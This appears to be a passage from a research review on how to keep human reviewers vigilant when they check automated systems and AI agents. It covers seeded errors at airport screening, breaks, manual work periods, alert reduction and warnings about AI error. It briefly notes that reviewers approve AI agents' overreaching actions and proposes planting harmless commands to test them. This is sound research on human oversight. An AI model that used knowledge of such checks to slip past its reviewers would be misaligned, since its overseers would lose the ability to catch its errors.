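TIP also records how many projected threats each screener detects. Buser and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose detection of projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, so TIP scores give some indication of how well screeners detect real objects. Because all the screeners worked with TIP, the study cannot show whether TIP improved their performance.

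Seeded errors can measure the detection rate of other reviewers in the same way. Suppose a reviewer checks 4,000 items a month and their employer adds 50 errors. If the reviewer catches 30, the estimated detection rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. If they also catch 6 of the system's own errors, the system probably made about 10, of which 4 got through. Seeding would also make errors about six times as common, so the reviewer might well do worse if the seeding stopped.

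The estimate is too optimistic if the seeded errors are easier to spot than the system's own. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the system's own errors, the 6 catches imply 20 errors and 14 misses. Buser and colleagues found such a gap at the airport, where screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests but a larger share of the projected threats. Detection of projected threats also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners became more skilled and perhaps because they got to know the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

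Some fakes are recognizable because they look wrong. Screeners in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) rated 34% of projected images as showing a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario. A bomb might seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same researchers, then tested 83 screeners on 600 of these images. Odd angles made threats easier to detect, but they were uncommon enough that removing them would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Fakes in text or code could be easier to recognize than fakes in X-ray images, especially if one person wrote them all.

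Seeded errors alone do not measure false alarms. The airport's system recorded hits and misses, so a screener could improve their score by flagging more bags. An employer who uses seeded errors should also track how many correct items each reviewer flags. Reviewers may also come to treat the exercise as a game of finding fakes. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it added no fake threat. They also recommend covert tests so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

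Resentment is also likely if employers use the scores unfairly. A score's reliability is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences instead of chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for individuals. Reaching it took an average of 214 projected threats per screener, and in the last six months of the study, 82% of screeners had seen too few. Some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores, so screeners may lose money because they happened to get difficult images. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, suggests that companies share results anonymously with the whole team. That would avoid unfair penalties, but it would also rule out Yin and colleagues' proposal to pay people for each seeded error they catch.

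It is unclear how much seeding adds to other safeguards. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. But a second reader doubles the reading time, so test cases could still be worthwhile for organizations that cannot afford one.

### Breaks, rotation and manual work

Breaks restored detection in Mackworth's clock test. At European airports, screeners may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time before taking a ten-minute break or rotating to another job at the checkpoint. In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) suggests that this rule probably came from traditional vigilance research and describes two tests of longer sessions.

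In one laboratory study, 71 professional screeners inspected X-ray images for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Breaks had no significant effect on detection, and sensitivity did not decline over the hour in either group. However, the screeners without breaks reported more distress, which could matter over months of work.

The second test took place at an airport over four months. Screeners in one group could work for up to an hour and stop earlier if they felt tired. They stopped after about 35 minutes on average. Across 1,170 sessions, their detection of projected threats fell with time only when they inspected many images per minute. They also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. Because tired screeners could leave, the study probably understates how much detection would fall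 if everyone had to work a full hour. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser cites, found that detection dropped by 2 percentage points over sessions of up to 30 minutes, again only when the workload was high.

These results are much less alarming than those from Mackworth's clock, perhaps because screeners decide when to move on to the next bag. People who review AI output at their own pace are in a similar position, so a limit on how many items they handle per minute might help more than a strict limit on session length. Rotation wastes little time when people move on to other useful work, but much more when they have to walk between a remote screening room and the checkpoint.

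Another remedy is to give the automated task back to the person for a while. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this with a flight simulation like the one in their earlier work on complacency. Participants supervised an automated engine display during three half-hour sessions while doing two other tasks by hand. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine display for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. A control group kept the automation throughout.

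All the groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then worked manually for ten minutes of the hour-and-a-half session, and both detected significantly more failures afterward than before. The experiment ended about 40 minutes after the manual period, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

It is also unclear why the manual period worked. During those ten minutes, participants had to find every engine fault themselves, not just the few the automation would have missed. The period was therefore also a burst of frequent targets, and may have helped for the same reason as the bursts in Wolfe's experiment. A software developer might do the equivalent by completing some tasks without the agent. This could also help preserve the skills Bainbridge worried about, but it gives up some of the time the agent saves.

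### Changing warnings and removing alerts

Designers can try to slow habituation by varying how a warning looks. The best test is the three-week phone experiment by Vance and colleagues. At the end, the 47 students whose warnings kept changing were still refusing clearly more of the dangerous requests than those whose warning always looked the same.

This remedy takes users almost no extra effort, although someone has to design the variations. Three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes as well.

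The alternative is to show fewer warnings. Hospitals have switched off drug alerts that doctors almost always override, but a higher acceptance rate afterward doesn't show that doctors are paying more attention. If doctors accept 100 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that nobody accepted, the acceptance rate doubles from 10% to 20%, even though doctors respond to the remaining alerts exactly as before. To find out whether doctors pay more attention, researchers have to compare responses to the same alerts before and after the change, or measure what happens to patients.

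A randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, which Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2024, tested the effect of switching off alerts for drug combinations that posed little risk in intensive care while keeping the alerts for dangerous ones. The units made the change at different, randomly chosen times so that the researchers could separate its effect from other trends. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). The improvement is modest, but it is evidence that the change led to better prescribing decisions. Doctors seem to have heeded the remaining alerts more.

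Hospitals can also keep the less important alerts but make them less intrusive. In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One displayed alerts differently according to severity, and the other displayed them all alike. For moderately severe interactions, where doctors could override the alert, they accepted 29% of alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second, though other differences between the hospitals may partly explain the gap. For the most severe interactions, they accepted 100% at the first hospital and 34% at the second, but this comparison isn't very informative because the first hospital's software did not let doctors go ahead with those combinations.

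Removing approval prompts for AI agents' harmless actions might work similarly, but Yan's participants approved about the same share of overreaching actions when they saw fewer, better-targeted prompts. Their sessions were short, though, so they had little time to tire of prompts, whereas the doctors in the Dutch trial had worked with unhelpful alerts for much longer.

### Making people think before they accept advice

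Reviewers who rely too much on a system may do better if they have to form their own opinion first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave recommendations that were sometimes wrong.

The researchers compared three ways of making people think. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for the recommendation, and others had to click to request it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong recommendations less often than when the recommendation and an explanation appeared immediately, but people still followed some wrong recommendations.

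Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so people who can choose their own tools or settings may turn such a feature off. The designs also tended to help people who enjoy thinking hard more than those who don't. Answering first also takes time, and a reviewer who has to do every task before seeing the AI's answer gets little benefit from the AI. Requiring it for only a small random sample of cases may be more practical. Answering first would suit a security analyst who judges whether an alert is real much better than a developer who approves commands, since the developer would have to work out what the agent should do next.

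Warning people about AI errors takes much less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with a made-up medical task. Participants judged whether a tissue sample showed a disease by deciding which of two cell colors was more common. In the first experiment, a simulated AI was right about 50 of 60 samples but always wrong about one type. The researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third nothing about its accuracy.

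| What participants learned about the AI | Mistakes on samples where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |

The first two messages mean the same thing, and the groups that received them did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The first and third groups differed significantly only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, when uninformed participants had begun to follow the AI more. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can be biased or wrong cut mistakes on such samples from about 30% to 17%.

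Participants in the first experiment who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates. They had noticed roughly how often it was wrong but followed its bad advice anyway. This suggests that the warning did more than correct beliefs about accuracy, perhaps by prompting those who received it to compare each recommendation with the sample.

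The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. Participants with both the AI and the warning still made more errors than this group, so the warning only partly undid the harm done by bad advice. The task was also short and easy. Like the accountability instructions in Le and Kunz's experiments, a warning is easy to add, but an employee who sees the same one every day may soon stop noticing it.

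### Field evidence and tests on AI agents

Few of these remedies have strong evidence from real work, and even fewer have any from people supervising AI agents.

| Remedy | Evidence outside the laboratory | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Good evidence that they measure detection, but not that they improve it | Used to measure refusals, not to improve them |
| More frequent targets with feedback | One field experiment, on labeling cells | None known |
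| Breaks and rotation | Longer sessions reduced detection only under a high workload | None known |
| Periodic manual work | None known | None known |
| Changing warnings | Three weeks of app installations on students' own phones | None known |
| Fewer alerts or prompts | A randomized trial in intensive care | One simulation, with no clear benefit |
| Answering before seeing advice | The main study was online, with a made-up task | None known |
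| Warnings about AI error | Experiments with a made-up task only | None known |

Removing low-value alerts has the best evidence of improving decisions at work. Seeded errors are the best-supported way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes, and an organization could use them to test any of the other remedies on its own reviewers. For example, it could vary the appearance of permission prompts for a random half of its developers and compare how many planted commands each group refused. The planted commands would have to be harmless if approved, which is easy to arrange for a file deletion because the software can report the deletion without carrying it out.

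Some advice to companies goes beyond this evidence. In American Banker's article about AI agents in banks, Coney recommends planting errors in AI output, rotating reviews between teams, bringing in outside experts and naming an "AI skeptic" each week to look for mistakes. The article reports no trials of these measures with AI agents. Rotation could do harm if the new reviewers know less about the work.
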